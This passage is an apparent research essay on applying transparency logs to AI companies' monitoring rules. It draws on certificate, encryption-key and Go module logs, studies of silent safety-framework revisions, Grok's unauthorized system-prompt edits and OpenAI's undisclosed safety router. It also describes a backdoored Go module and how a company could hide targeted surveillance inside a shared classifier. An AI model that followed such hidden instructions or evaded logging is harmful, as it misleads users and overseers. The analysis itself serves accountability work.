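Certificate Transparency works largely because browsers refuse unlogged certificates. The browser runs on the user's device, and its maker is usually a different company from the certificate authority. If an authority doesn't log a certificate, most visitors can't open the customer's website.

Most chatbot users have no equivalent, because the AI company also supplies the app or web page. A business customer that writes its own software could use attestation to refuse to connect to a server running an unlogged classifier.

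Refusal can also cause outages. If a hospital's software followed the browsers' example, a clerical error like those of late 2025 could cut off its AI service until someone corrected the log. Chrome reduces this risk by turning off enforcement in copies that are more than 70 days out of date. An AI customer might want a similar exception, but it would have to make sure that the AI company couldn't trigger it deliberately.

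Even perfect enforcement proves only that a log entry exists. Two operators' logs contained the google.com precertificate, so a browser might well have accepted the resulting certificate. Google caught it because the company knew it had never requested one.

### Who would recognize a wrong entry

A domain owner can usually judge a certificate by checking whether they requested it. Meiklejohn and colleagues make the same point about encryption keys, where only the user knows whether they recently added or changed one. Nobody outside an AI company has this kind of knowledge about a threshold. If the log shows a change from 0.80 to 0.75, a reader can't tell from the numbers whether the company is responding to a new method of making nerve agents or expanding its monitoring for a government. The company knows the reason, but the log is meant to check the company.

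Some monitoring rules do have something like an owner. A child safety charity could recognize a match-list entry that carried its name but had never been submitted by it. A business customer could spot a retention period longer than the one in its contract. The US National Nuclear Security Administration might notice if Anthropic's description of its nuclear classifier no longer resembled the indicators the agency had supplied. Each of these parties would protect one part of the system, and none would have a particular reason to look for a filter on political speech.

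The Symantec case suggests another way to catch some errors, which is to check certificates against a written standard. The 2,458 certificates for unregistered domains had no owner who could complain, but everyone could agree that they were wrong because the industry's rules require an authority to check that the buyer controls the domain. Ayer also needed no inside knowledge to question an organization called "test".

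An AI company could publish such a standard for its monitors. For example, it could promise never to flag lawful criticism of a government, never to keep unflagged chats for longer than 30 days, and never to send flags to a new recipient without a named legal basis. Any reader could then compare each log entry with these promises, and software could check the simpler promises. A promise to flag only "harmful" content would be of little use because nearly any change could satisfy it.

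Written standards would work best for retention periods and recipients, which people can state exactly. For a classifier, readers would also need published test results.

### What would happen after a bad entry

Exposure damaged Symantec because browser makers could end its certificate business. They could also take milder steps. Google first demanded more logging and an outside audit, then shortened the validity of some certificates, and finally removed trust completely. In the 1.1.1.1 case, Microsoft began to block the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare notified it. Mozilla had never trusted Fina, so it had no trust to withdraw.

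Chrome's policy now also requires certificate authorities to report incidents publicly and answer questions from Chrome within 14 days. An AI company could accept similar duties more easily than a threat to its whole business.

Hicks describes a gap between publishing information and being able to punish misbehavior. He cites the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's argument that transparency can complement regulation but not replace it, because citizens lack the time and resources to demand and analyze the data. The history of certificate logs supports this. Independent researchers found many of the bad entries, but the penalties had to come from browser makers.

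Browser makers could also punish Symantec relatively easily, because a website could buy a replacement certificate elsewhere without visitors noticing. A company that has built its products around one AI model would find it harder to switch to another. Consumers could switch more easily, but each would have little influence alone.

Browser makers had a written rule to enforce and no obvious interest in protecting Symantec. Both conditions may be missing when a company repurposes an AI monitor. If the company accurately logs a new political category, it may have broken no law, and the government that could punish it may have asked for the category.

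## What logs of encryption keys and software have caught and missed

Anyone can read every entry in a certificate log. That would not suit some monitoring rules, because an AI company may set special rules for one bank or country, and the bank would not want its competitors to read them. Messaging companies had a similar problem with encryption keys, because they needed a record that users could check but didn't want to publish a list of their users. Several now run logs that let people check their own entries without seeing anyone else's.

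### How a messaging service could hand out a false key

In an end-to-end encrypted app, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. When Bob writes to Alice, his phone gets her public key from the service and encrypts the message with it. Only the matching private key, which stays on Alice's phone, can decrypt the message.

Bob's phone has to trust the key that the service returns for Alice. If a hacker or a government makes the service return a third person's key instead, that person can read Bob's message, encrypt it again with Alice's real key and pass it on. Neither Bob nor Alice would notice. Yen (2026) describes this attack on users of the messaging app Signal in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*. She considers it unlikely because it would require an outsider to break into a major cloud provider or a privileged insider to target a specific account.

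Users can defend themselves by meeting in person and comparing long codes derived from their keys. But a new phone usually means a new key, so they have to repeat the comparison.

### CONIKS and the self-checking phone

Melara, Blankstein and colleagues (2015), in *CONIKS*, designed a way for phones to do this work. The service keeps a verifiable map from each username to that user's keys. At regular intervals, such as once an hour, it signs the map's root hash together with a hash of the previous signed root. Each version is therefore linked to the one before it. Phones then use the map in two ways:

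1. Before Bob writes to Alice, his phone looks up her key and receives a proof that the key is in the current map.
2. In every interval, Alice's phone looks up her own name and checks that the map contains only keys she recognizes.

The second check is the main advance over certificate logs. A domain owner has to search everyone's certificates or pay someone else to do it, whereas Alice's phone needs only a short proof about one entry. The phone can also check that the entry is correct, because it created the key.

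Phones check for a split view, in which Alice sees one map and Bob another, by getting the signed root that other providers have seen and comparing it with their own.

These checks use little data. For a service with about four billion users and hourly updates, Melara and colleagues calculated that each phone would download about 17.6 kB a day to check its own entry. Comparing roots would take another 2.5 kB a day for each provider. On one server, their prototype took 2.6 seconds to add 1,000 keys to a directory of 10 million users.

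The map also has to hide who uses the service. If a user's position were a hash of the username, the proof for one user would reveal part of a neighbor's position, and an attacker could hash millions of likely names to find a match. CONIKS instead computes each position with a function that needs the service's secret key, although anyone can verify the result. Later systems use a slightly stronger version called a verifiable random function. Each name must have exactly one valid position, or the service could give Alice two entries and show the real one to her and the false one to Bob. The map stores a commitment to the user's keys at that position rather than the keys themselves.

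CONIKS detects a false key only after the service has published it. The affected user then needs to warn others through a channel that the service can't block. She may also be unable to prove that she didn't add the key, because the service can claim that she lost her phone and asked for a replacement key. Melara and colleagues therefore offer a stricter setting, in which the old key must sign any new one. Other phones would then reject a false key because it would lack a valid signature, but a user who had lost the old key could never recover the account name.

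### WhatsApp, Messenger, iMessage and Signal

WhatsApp, which launched a key log in 2023, publishes key changes in batches and calls each new version of its directory an epoch. Since September 2024, Cloudflare has audited these epochs and posted the results on a public dashboard, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit*.

*Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, by Meunier and Galicer, describes the auditor's two jobs. The auditor first confirms that the epochs are in sequence and that it has not already signed a different version with the same number, then signs and timestamps the new epoch, as a witness does in the designs described earlier. A slower program then checks that WhatsApp changed the tree only in permitted ways. Cloudflare sees hashes but no names, phone numbers or keys. WhatsApp also publishes the proofs, so anyone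 can repeat the second check.

That matters because, as Meiklejohn and colleagues point out, users usually can't tell whether an auditor is doing its job. Few people are likely to repeat Cloudflare's checks, but they could if they suspected it of signing without doing them.

The audit was harder to run than its design suggested. *Auditing Key Transparency*, a talk by Cloudflare and WhatsApp engineers Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, explains that the log was meant to publish a new epoch every 30 seconds. During one incident it stopped publishing, and updates piled up. Proofs grew to six times their usual size, and Cloudflare had not provided enough computing capacity to check them. The speakers reported that neither the log nor the auditor had been corrupted. An AI company that logged ten changes a day would not build up such a backlog, but it would still need to decide whether a new rule could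 take effect while its auditor was offline.

In November 2025, Meta extended the system to one-on-one encrypted chats on Messenger. People often use Messenger on several devices, each with its own key, so the directory grows quickly. Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) reports a new epoch about every two minutes, each with hundreds of thousands of keys, and a total of billions of entries so far.

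Contact Key Verification for iMessage, which Apple announced in 2023, has users' devices do more of the checking. Its log was then receiving more than two billion entries a week, while one of the largest certificate logs had received about two billion in four years, according to Apple's *Advancing iMessage security*. A user's devices compare the log with their own encrypted list of that user's devices, which Apple can't read or change. They also put hashes of the log into a small share of the messages they send, so that recipients' devices can look for a split view. Researchers had found in 2020 that almost nobody was using this method, called gossip.

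Apple acknowledged that some faults remain that only an outside auditor can detect. It launched the feature with an internal auditor and promised to share its plans for public auditing in 2024. The feature is optional, and Alice gets a warning about Bob's key only if both have turned it on.

Signal added its own version in August 2026. Its app requires signatures from three auditors, run by Signal, Cloudflare and the security firm Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits wrote its auditing software from scratch, so a bug in Signal's reference code would not automatically affect it. The firm provides the service without pay (Trail of Bits, 2026).

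| Service | Start | Scale or pace | Who looks for a split view |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 2023 | Designed to publish every 30 seconds | Cloudflare |
| iMessage | 2023 | Over 2 billion entries a week | Users' devices and, at launch, an internal auditor |
| Messenger | 2025 | Publishes about every 2 minutes | Cloudflare |
| Signal | 2026 | Auditors' signatures must be no more than a week old | Signal, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits |

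Cloudflare appears in three of the four rows. If it made a mistake or came under pressure from a government, users of all three apps would be affected, although Signal's users would still have Trail of Bits. AI companies that all chose the same witness would create the same weakness.

### What the key logs have missed or can't see

None of these companies appears to have announced that its log caught a false key. Perhaps nobody has tried to insert one since the logs began, or perhaps attackers prefer easier methods, such as breaking into the phone. The record therefore shows that key logs can run at enormous scale, but not how well they catch attacks.

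If someone compromised Signal and added a false key for Alice in the correct format, the auditors would still sign the new version of the log, because they can check how the log changed but not whether Alice asked for the change. Yen explains that Alice's phone has to find the false entry and that Bob's phone should also look up her key again later. The attacker might restore the right key after a few hours, and Bob would then see that it had changed. But her key would also change if she got a new phone, so he would have to ask her which had happened.

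A split view on Signal could also last up to a week before the app warned anyone, and a false key could do a lot of damage in that time. The warning is vague, since users see only that automatic verification is "currently unavailable", which can have harmless causes. Apple's designers set a better goal of making warnings rare and accurate so that people would take them seriously.

Users have to start Signal's check by hand for each contact, and they need the contact's current phone number, so the check doesn't work for someone they know only by username. It also can't detect a thief who has taken over a contact's account, because the thief's key is then the account's actual key.

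### Rules for one customer or one country

An AI company could use the same kind of map for rules that differ between customers. Suppose it has 50,000 business customers, including a hospital whose contract bars the company from keeping flagged chats for more than 30 days. The hospital's entry would hold a commitment to its retention period, its classifier version and the list of people who may receive its flags. The hospital's software would check the entry every hour. Each check would use a proof of about 16 hashes, or roughly 500 bytes, so the proofs would total about 12 kB a day.

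If someone at the company changed the hospital's retention period to two years in the map, the hospital would find out within an hour, and a rival hospital would learn nothing. If the company showed the hospital an old version of the map, the witnesses' signatures would not match or would be out of date.

The stricter CONIKS setting would also be useful here. The contract could require the hospital's signature on any change to its entry. Then the company could not claim that the hospital had asked for the longer period, and an unsigned change would be evidence of a breach. Emergency changes to a classifier would need an exception, because otherwise an absent hospital administrator could delay a fix for weeks.

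A map could also prove that an account has no special entry. Such a proof is stronger for accounts than for rule names, because a customer knows its own account number and would notice if the company changed it. For a rule that covers a whole country, the company could publish the entry so that everyone there could check it.

Bob's phone accepts only keys that are in the map, so a false key must be there to work. An AI company, however, can apply an unlogged monitoring rule on its own servers. For automatic rules, the hospital's software would therefore also need attestation that the server reads its settings from the map.

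The customer may also be the wrong person to check the entry. If an employer asks the AI company to flag staff who discuss joining a union, the employer will look at its entry and find what it ordered. The employees have the most reason to object, but they could check the entry only if the company gave every user, not just the account's owner, a way to open the commitment.

Hiding entries from outsiders also hides how many special arrangements exist. In Melara and colleagues' design, a service can add dummy entries so that nobody can count its users. An AI company that did this could have special rules for 40 governments and look the same as one that had none. It should therefore publish the number of nonstandard entries of each type, even if their contents stay private. A map would also be unsuitable for wiretaps, because an order about one suspect could not go in an entry that the suspect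 can read.

### One release for everyone

Logs of software releases, often called binary transparency, make it harder to target one person with a malicious update. For example, a government could order a phone company to send a journalist a correctly signed update containing spyware, while everyone else received the ordinary version. If the device or its owner checks that the log contains the update's hash before trusting it, the company would have to put the journalist's version in a public log, where researchers could ask why it existed.

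Google keeps a log of this kind for the system software on its Pixel phones. Sigstore, a project for open-source software, runs a public log of software signatures, many of them tied to the signer's email address or other online account. A developer can search it for releases that someone else signed in their name, much as a domain owner searches for unexpected certificates.

The log for the programming language Go has a stricter rule, with one fixed hash for each version of a module, a package of code that other programs can reuse. Cox and Valsorda (2019) proposed it under the name "checksum database". It works like this:

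1. A programmer asks for version 1.3.1 of a module. The Go software downloads the module, by default from a mirror that stores copies of public modules, and computes its hash.
2. If the programmer's project already has a hash on file for that version, the software compares the two.
3. If not, it looks the hash up in the checksum database.
4. If the hashes differ, the software refuses to use the module.

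The third step was new. A project's own file could catch a module that changed after the first download, but not one that already differed from everyone else's copy at that point. With the database, everyone who downloads a given version must get the same copy.

A web page's code can change on every visit. In 2022, WhatsApp and Cloudflare announced a partial solution, a browser extension called Code Verify. As Meunier and Galicer describe, it hashes the code running in WhatsApp's web version and compares the result with the hash Cloudflare holds. An AI company could use a similar extension to show that all visitors get the same chatbot page, but it would not check the classifiers on the company's servers.

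### The false BoltDB

BoltDB, published at github.com/boltdb/bolt, is a Go database module that 8,367 other packages depend on. Someone published an imitation at github.com/boltdb-go/bolt that worked as a database but also contained a backdoor, which connected to a remote server and ran whatever commands it received. Go's mirror stored the imitation in November 2021.

The attacker then changed version 1.3.1 on GitHub, a website where many programmers publish their code, so that it pointed to a clean copy. People who reviewed the module there saw nothing wrong, but those who installed it with Go's tools got the backdoor because the mirror kept serving the first copy. The backdoor remained available for more than three years, until *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) exposed it on February 4, 2025. A scanner made by Socket, the security company that published the report, had identified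 the module as malicious. By February 5, the module was in Go's public vulnerability database, where its *Vulnerability Report* (2025) lists all versions as affected.

The damage was probably small. Jones, a reporter for The Register, found only two recorded imports of the module, both by one cryptocurrency project with seven followers. Go doesn't count downloads, so nobody knows the full number.

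The Go system worked as intended. It gave everyone the same copy and stopped the attacker from replacing it later, which also preserved the evidence. Boychenko still considers fixed versions a net benefit for security. But neither the mirror nor the checksum database checks whether a module is safe, so a programmer who mistyped the address received a valid hash for a malicious program.

The reviewers who looked on GitHub read a copy that the log's hash didn't cover, and readers of an AI company's log could easily make the same mistake. If a company put its monitoring policy on a website and only a hash in the log, journalists would read the website, which the company could change at any time. To check the text, they would have to download it, hash it and compare the result with the log. Few would bother, so the log's own pages should display the exact text that the hash covers.

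Valsorda notes that Go's main documentation site still links to code hosts whose contents nobody has checked against the database. Newer viewers show the code that Go's tools would download, and Go's developers plan to add a command that compares a local copy with the database. Authors could also use the command to check that the database holds the right version of their own work.

Socket asked for the false BoltDB to be removed from the mirror and also reported the attacker's GitHub repository and account. Google responded by pointing to tools that analyze what a module can do, according to *Typosquat supply chain attack targets Go developers*. A database that opens connections to an unknown server is suspicious even if nobody has read its code. Software could screen an AI company's log in a similar way and alert people whenever an entry adds a recipient or lengthens retention, though this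 screening would be much less useful for a new classifier file.

Removing a file from a mirror doesn't remove its hash from an append-only log. Entries added by mistake also stay there, as *Verifying Go reproducible builds* points out after finding some. An AI company would have to correct a wrong entry by adding another, and it should never log a customer's name or a user's words, because it could not remove them.

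### Who reads software logs

Nobody appears to have published a count of the people who regularly watch software logs. One good example is Source Spotter, an independent service that rebuilds Go's own releases from source code to check that they match the files Google distributes. Google could in theory give Source Spotter alone a source file with a backdoor, and the rebuilt release would then match a compromised one. The service therefore publishes the hash of every source file it uses, so that other people can check that their copies match.

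Key logs also have few auditors, and Galicer and colleagues give three reasons. The technology is new, and few people understand its guarantees. Several incompatible designs exist, although a standard is in progress. The logs are so large that checking them is expensive, or slow on an ordinary computer.

The last reason would not apply to an AI company's log, which an old laptop could check. The second would apply if every AI company invented its own format. The first would be a bigger problem, because a reader would need to understand both the log and the rules in it. Hicks similarly argues that open-source software is not necessarily safer than closed software, because someone still needs the time and skill to find and repair its faults. For example, any Go programmer who downloaded the false BoltDB could read its code, but the attacker had hidden the remote server's address inside three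 large numbers with names that suggested size limits.

### Targeted and universal changes

Suppose an AI company wants to monitor 50 journalists who are investigating a minister. It could do this in several ways, and the logs would be better at exposing some of these ways than others.

| Method | What could expose it |
|---|---|
| Log a special rule for the 50 accounts | The journalists' software, when it checks their entries |
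| Run a separate classifier on the servers that handle their chats | Attestation, plus a log watcher who asks why there are two classifiers |
| Add the minister's scandal to the classifier that everyone uses | A reader or tester who knows about the scandal |
| Apply an unlogged rule on servers without attestation | A whistleblower, a court or an inspector |

In the first two cases, the company treats some people differently from others. A log watcher can find this without knowing anything about politics, because the software only has to detect an unexpected entry or a second release. Key logs and software logs would help most in these two cases, so a company that knew this would have a good reason to choose the third method.

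The third method gives all users the same classifier, so every hash matches and every witness signs. The rule still mostly affects the journalists and their sources, since few other people discuss the scandal. The company could even write a condition into the shared software that applied only to the account numbers of the journalists and their sources.

A universal rule does have drawbacks for the company. It would flag some users who had only read about the scandal, and it would put the evidence in a file that any auditor could demand. If the company published the rule's text, one reader who recognized the minister's name would be enough to expose its purpose. If it published only the hash of a classifier, thousands of people could confirm that the same rule applied to all of them without knowing what it was.

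## Undisclosed changes at AI developers

Outsiders can't count the monitoring rules that AI developers change in private, but two studies in 2026 checked how fully developers report other kinds of change. In some documented cases, the public learned of a change from odd answers, an unfamiliar model name or an email from the company.

### What release notes cover

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They asked 29 questions about each, such as whether customers can request a fixed version of a model. The average was 16.4 out of 37 points, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

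| Practice | Companies, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Keeps public release notes | 8 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Describes changes in how existing models behave | 3 or 4 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 |
| Lets outsiders match the system in use to its safety evaluation | 0 |

The question in the fourth row is the closest to monitoring rules, because it covered changes to refusals, safety filters and content policy. Seven of the nine companies did not report such changes in their release notes.

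Most of the companies published a lot about safety, but little of it was clearly linked to the system customers were using. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but software developers request versions with names such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't say which dated version produced its results. Anthropic came closest to making this link. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 says the company tested the final released version, although some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards.

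A model can also change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" went through ten releases in 19 months. DeepSeek documented them, so anyone who read its notes could track the changes. Chatbot users have less information, because none of the seven companies with a comparable chatbot said which dated model version the chatbot used.

Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven companies that host other developers' models. Six of them met three of the four criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. Hosts don't always follow the developer's schedule for retiring models. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon planned to offer it on its cloud until September. An entry in Anthropic's log might therefore not describe how another company monitors the same model, so the scope field should name the hosts the entry covers.

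One author assigned all the scores, and the other checked whether the evidence supported them but didn't score the companies again. For the third row of the table, the count is four companies in the paper's text but three in its figures. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of a practice, though the company may still follow it internally.

The questions also don't cover retention periods or who receives flags, so a company could earn full marks and then quietly double how long it keeps flagged chats.

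### Revisions to safety frameworks

*Silent Revision*, by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, examines safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. The public can usually read both the old and new versions of these documents. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

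| Change | The company's account | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models | Gave both the old rule and the new one | Announced |
| Microsoft went from discussing improvements every six months to at least every twelve | "Adjusting the update cadence" | Partly announced |
| OpenAI dropped a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access, leaving an optional clause on outside testing | Nothing | Silent |

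xAI published no account of its four revisions. The other eight contained 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and left out 118. By the lenient standard, which counts only the omissions, 30% of the changes were silent. By the strict standard, which also counts the partly announced ones, 64% were.

Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. By the strict standard, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. By the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers were therefore about as likely to mention a weakening as a strengthening, but they described weakenings more vaguely. Zhu doesn't infer that developers meant to hide anything, since the people who write these accounts may be most enthusiastic about the new measures.

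Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had set the threshold for one danger level at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from its 2020–2024 rate. The next version removed the number and the dates and compared progress with "historical rates". The company's announcement said vaguely that it had "sharpened" its definitions. If an AI company logged a similar change to a monitor's threshold, readers would learn more from the old and new values than from a description like "sharpened".

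Longer explanations were not clearly better:

| Revision | Words in the company's account | Separate items | Material changes | Silent by the strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 3 | 86 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 1,971 | 12 | 42 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 6 | 27 | 48% |
| Microsoft, version 1 to 2026 | 291 | 6 | 21 | 86% |

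Across the eight revisions, accounts of the changes that listed more separate items tended to omit fewer changes, while length made less difference, but eight revisions are too few to establish either pattern. The share of changes omitted was no lower after January 2026, when a California law began requiring developers to justify material changes.

The most complete account was a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for most of its revisions, though not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu traced one redlined revision and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. Anthropic's written summaries did not disclose two of them by the strict standard. Neither the redline nor the summaries indicated whether those two changes made the framework stricter or looser. A log of monitoring rules should therefore include both a redline and a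 description of each change, at least for rules that are safe to publish.

These percentages depend heavily on judgment, much of it made by language models. A Claude model first coded all 710 commitments. Zhu reviewed 244 of the results individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45. Other runs and other Claude models then repeated some or all of the coding, but no second person did. After Zhu reexamined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The line between "silent" and "partly announced" is evidently hard to draw, so the strict figure is more reliable. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study, so coding by people with no connection to any of the companies would help remove doubts about bias.

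The study measures changes to policy documents, so its 64% figure for unannounced changes doesn't cover classifiers. Nobody outside a company could calculate such a figure for classifiers without seeing both versions of each one. The study does show that a company's summary of its own changes can be incomplete even when readers can check it against the documents. A company would face less pressure to write a complete summary of changes to a secret classifier.

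### Missing versions and replaced files

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its main safety framework. Its changelog describes four versions issued between December 2025 and July 2026. According to *Silent Revision*, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the website hosting the document, so readers could see what the company said had changed but couldn't verify it. In the March 2026 entry, Anthropic says it revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Without the December text, readers can't tell whether the tiers became stricter.

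If Anthropic had logged a hash of each version, anyone who had saved a copy could prove that it was genuine. But a hash can't restore a text that nobody kept, so the log or an independent archive should hold the full text of rules that a company has already made public.

Zhu also found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected surname or a repaired link, but two changed the commitments in Meta's framework. The framework had covered models that "match or" exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. One edit deleted "match or", so the framework no longer covered a model that only equaled its rivals. Copies downloaded a few weeks apart could therefore contain different rules under the same version label.

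A log would make this kind of change easy to detect, because software could alert readers as soon as the published file no longer matched the logged hash, even if the company considered the edit too minor to announce.

### Changes to Grok's system prompt

In 2025, xAI twice blamed improper changes to a system prompt for the behavior of its chatbot, Grok. A system prompt tells a model how to answer and, unlike a monitoring rule, doesn't flag anything. But a company can change either without altering the model, so the cases show how such a change can get past the company's controls.

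The first case came to light in February. Grok had named Elon Musk, xAI's owner, and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, Musk's social network, but its answers then became milder. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI admitted that someone had changed the prompt to shield the two men and blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI.

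The second change took place at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, according to a company statement quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. It affected the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. The bot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player or a picture of a dog. New York Times reporter Aric Toler documented the pattern the same day. Two days later, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI didn't name the person.

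xAI promised stricter reviews and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also said it would publish its system prompts on GitHub so that the public could "give feedback on every prompt change", according to Beebom's *xAI Responds to Grok’s “White Genocide” Posts, Blames Unauthorized Modification*. Anthropic had also made its prompts public, as techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* notes, although Neowin called xAI's move a first for a frontier AI company. xAI's repository covers both the chat assistant and the bot on X.

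Less than two months later, the published record proved incomplete. Grok had produced antisemitic replies in July, and xAI, in explaining them, quoted a prompt that told the chatbot not to be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, a software developer, pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text did not appear in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison recommended that it update automatically whenever the company put a new prompt into use.

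In May, the bot behaved so strangely that people noticed the same day. A log entry could have warned the public only a few hours earlier, and would mainly have provided the exact wording of the change. Until xAI explained the change, people relied partly on Grok's claims about its own instructions, and chatbots can invent such claims. In February, the answers were only milder, which a user could easily have taken for ordinary variation. An entry showing an instruction to protect Musk and Trump would have been much clearer evidence.

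But someone who had bypassed the review process would probably have bypassed a voluntary log too. To prevent this, the bot would have to reject any prompt without a log entry. A log that xAI filled in by hand could also have missed the July text, just as the repository did. GitHub also offers weaker protection than a transparency log, because a repository's owner can rewrite its history, much as the attacker did in the BoltDB case.

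Published prompts also don't show the other ways a company can control a chatbot. In tests that April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests xAI might have retrained the model or adjusted how the model selected words. The tests don't establish the cause, since chatbots' answers vary. When someone called for transparency about these other controls, an xAI engineer replied "Good point". An AI company's log would likewise need to cover every component that can affect what a monitor flags, including any instructions it receives.

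### OpenAI's safety router

In September 2025, OpenAI tested a system that could send a ChatGPT user's message to a model other than the one the user had chosen. It was closer to an AI monitor because it examined conversations and treated some of them differently.

OpenAI had described part of its ChatGPT message routing in advance. On September 2, it announced routing for people in "acute distress", according to a timeline in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a self-published paper by lex-au. On September 27, someone reported on X that technical data from the service showed messages going to an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". The next day, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the test in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Turley wrote that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and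 emotional topics". He said each switch was temporary and applied to a single message, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked.

The Decoder points out that Turley's description was broader than the one from early September. A conversation about a painful divorce, for instance, is emotional even if the person isn't in acute distress. Readers couldn't tell from the two statements whether OpenAI had widened the rule during the month or had only described it more narrowly at first.

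Users could not turn the routing off, and it wasn't clear to them when a switch had happened, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. One complained of "secret safety routers". A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), later quoted the company as saying that some rerouted replies are marked "Used GPT-5". From this note, a user can learn that something in the message triggered the router, but not which rule applied.

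Users could have learned about the router before September 27 from a log entry that defined the category, and the entry's timestamp would have shown whether the rule had widened. It's unclear how much sooner they would have known, because Turley didn't say when the test began. The log would also have needed to cover tests, since a company could otherwise wait to log a feature until it had finished testing it.

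People discovered the router because the service exposed the other model's name. If OpenAI had only copied sensitive conversations to a reviewer, without changing the model, people would have had no unfamiliar name to find. A log entry would be more valuable for that kind of silent flagging than for the router.

Outsiders also can't easily observe the rules for police referrals. OpenAI's 2026 statement that it notifies the police sounds firmer than its 2025 statement that it "may refer" threats to them, but the new wording doesn't prove that the company changed its rule or now refers more people. A log could record the exact criteria given to reviewers. It could also record the number of referrals each month, which would show whether new wording had changed the outcome.

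### Anthropic's retention periods

Anthropic told users directly about a major change in how long it keeps their chats. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, dated August 28, 2025, the company asked consumers whether it could train models on their conversations. If they agreed, it would keep their chats for five years; if they refused, it would still keep them for 30 days. The change covered only new or resumed chats, and business customers were exempt.

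Users saw the choice in a pop-up window and received an email, according to Wheeler (2025) in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Wheeler works for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to the terms of online services, and published her summary the day after the announcement. A log entry made at the same time would not have revealed the change any sooner.

It would have preserved some details, though. The day after the announcement, *Claude users must opt out of data training before Sept 28 deadline* (Çıtak, 2025) reported a deadline of September 28. Anthropic's post still has its original date but now gives a deadline of October 8, and its main text doesn't mention an earlier one. The company most likely gave users more time and edited the page. This edit would have helped users, but a company could change a retention period on an old page in the same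 way.

Old versions also help readers see which parts of an announcement are new. Wheeler noted that Anthropic might still use flagged conversations after a user opted out of training. An earlier privacy policy, which Anthropic keeps online, already let the company use flagged chats to train models for its Trust and Safety team. A flag can therefore affect future monitoring as well as how long a chat is kept.

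Anthropic's help pages contain smaller changes that are harder to interpret. In July 2024, *How long do you store my personal data* said that the company kept safety classifiers' scores for seven years "for all products", without limiting this to flagged chats. By 2026, as noted earlier, the equivalent page included that limit. The older page may have been badly worded, but if both pages were accurate, the change was a large improvement in privacy. At its original threshold, the service in the earlier worked example would keep scores for 5,000 conversations a day instead of all 10 million.

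Anthropic also shortened the time it keeps data submitted as feedback. The 2024 page gave the period as ten years, and the August 2025 announcement set it at five. The announcement called this a "new" period but didn't mention the ten years, so readers could easily have mistaken the reduction for an increase. If a log had recorded the old and new values, they could have seen that the period was now shorter.

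Another edit changed the description of the systems that can cause Anthropic to keep a chat for two years by flagging it. On its help page, Anthropic called them "trust and safety classifiers" in June 2026 and "automated trust and safety systems" by July. The second phrase could include match lists or other software that isn't a classifier, or it could be another name for the same tools, and outsiders can't tell which from the wording. If the log had a new entry for the page's text but none for the systems that flag chats, readers who trusted the log to be complete would have some evidence that only the wording had changed.

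Anthropic already keeps a voluntary changelog for its privacy policy, with entries that vary in detail. In the May 2025 entry, Anthropic reported adding a reference to a particular program in section 10, which a reader could check quickly. In the February 2025 entry, it reported "minor updates" to clarify how people can use its services. Because the company keeps at least some old policies online, readers can sometimes check even a vague entry by comparing the texts. They couldn't do this for the withdrawn versions of the compliance framework.

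Anthropic also says it keeps a "tamper-proof log" of each time an employee reads a conversation retained under the 30-day rule for its most capable models, and that reviewers can't suppress or modify the entries. The log protects users from an employee who reads their chats without permission. But it doesn't record changes to the rules, so users would not learn from it if the company authorized more employees to read their chats.

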